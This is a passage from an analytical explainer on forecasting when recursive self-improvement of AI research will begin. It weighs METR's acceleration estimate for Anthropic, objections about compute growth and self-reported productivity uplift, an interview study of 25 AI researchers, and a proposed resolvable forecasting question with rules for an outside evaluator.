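One objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied AI's role in AI research, but people who expect superintelligence much later usually argue that other work depends on data nobody has collected, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. This is a good objection to the forecast of a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028, but it doesn't affect the forecast for SAR.

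Faster growth in computing power for experiments may also have contributed to the acceleration. Tadepalli notes that METR discounted only faster growth in training compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, experiment compute growing at twice its usual rate would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If that effect multiplies with the others, the others need to account for only a factor of about 1.5 (1.9 / 1.24). The doubled rate is only Tadepalli's illustration, but he thinks it extremely likely that experiment compute has grown faster than usual, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. In that case, AI would have indirectly caused some of the extra growth, but a forecaster who extends the trend would have to ask how long Anthropic can keep adding chips so quickly.

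Tadepalli also doubts that staff are as productive as they report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at a factor of 12, and his earlier explainer used 7. He now calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its frontier models. This is because his figures imply that seven times the speed is worth about 49 times the staff, so one researcher in 50 with AI would be enough to match the full staff without it.

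OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of the team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, the headcount figure implies an uplift of only about 1.3 (the square root of 1 / 0.6), which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12 percent. However, the question compared new models with an older one that was already useful, so the 1.3 leaves out that model's contribution. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher.

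Forecasters also disagree about how much uplift it takes to double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5, the AI Futures Project's model about 8, and Cotra 10. Anthropic had suggested roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40. An uplift of 7 would more than double the pace by the lowest estimate but fall far short by the highest.

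Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with its rivals' in the autumn, although its reported automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This suggests that AI's help does not yet determine which company leads. He accepts that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

Naam objects that AI does much worse on real work than the forecasts assume. The task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times those he derived from OpenAI's internal data, and the gap had grown between June and October. This counts more against the scenario than against the November update, since most of the update's methods do not start from time horizons. His data is also limited to OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic may be ahead of both. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that rising index scores will soon bring the judgement a SAR needs.

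### What 25 researchers expected

AI researchers were already divided over this before the acceleration at Anthropic began. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits.

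Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually does more of the research by itself. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas.

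Participants disagreed mainly about what happens next. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Company researchers said they had personally seen earlier objections fail, though some also mentioned that strong believers often leave academia to join these companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors.

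The interviews don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

Eth and Davidson defined ASARA as AI that could replace any remote research worker. Field and colleagues borrowed the term but told participants that it meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which Claude already does. A participant who expected ASARA soon may therefore have been predicting something that has since happened, while still thinking SAR was decades away.

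Participants suggested very different signs that would change their minds, including long stretches of correct code, a newly discovered algorithm, a tenfold uplift for researchers, and laboratories that no longer need researchers. A forecasting researcher among them saw a problem with any precise threshold: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it was supposed to mark.

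### Rewriting "When will RSI begin?"

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 precise enough to prove true or false. It also describes what would have to happen first, so that readers can judge the prediction before the deadline.

"When will RSI begin?" needs more rewriting, because some people think it already has. Mowshowitz says there is no single moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point where RSI has "clearly begun in earnest". By then people are increasingly out of the loop, and the pace is rising in a way that we should expect to continue. Nobody can check on the day whether that expectation is right. A question that people could eventually answer would be:

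> By the end of 2028, will Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind have had a 12-month period in which its models improved at least three times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025? Without AI's help, would they have improved no more than twice as fast as in that earlier period?

The answer is yes only if both parts are true. It also needs some rules:

- An outside evaluator with access to the company's unredacted data judges both parts and publishes the answer by the middle of 2029.
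- The evaluator uses a capability index and fixes the method of analysis before the 12 months begin. The index must include tests that the best models cannot yet pass.
- All models count, released or not, from the day they finished training.
- If no company gives an evaluator enough access, the question has no answer. Treating it as a "no" would reward secrecy.

The threshold is three because METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about two. A threshold of two would mostly lead forecasters to argue again about the past year, whereas a threefold pace would show that the acceleration had continued. The second part of the question avoids the phrase "due to AI", so forecasters don't have to choose between an additive and a multiplicative split. The evaluator still has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which is the hardest judgement.

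This version separates views that the original question lumps together. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 and no slowdown should give "yes" a high probability. Someone who shares Tadepalli's view of experiment compute could expect the pace to triple and still answer "no", because too much of the speedup would come from more chips. A forecaster should also give separate probabilities for the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, since a single expected date can't include the chance that the event never happens.
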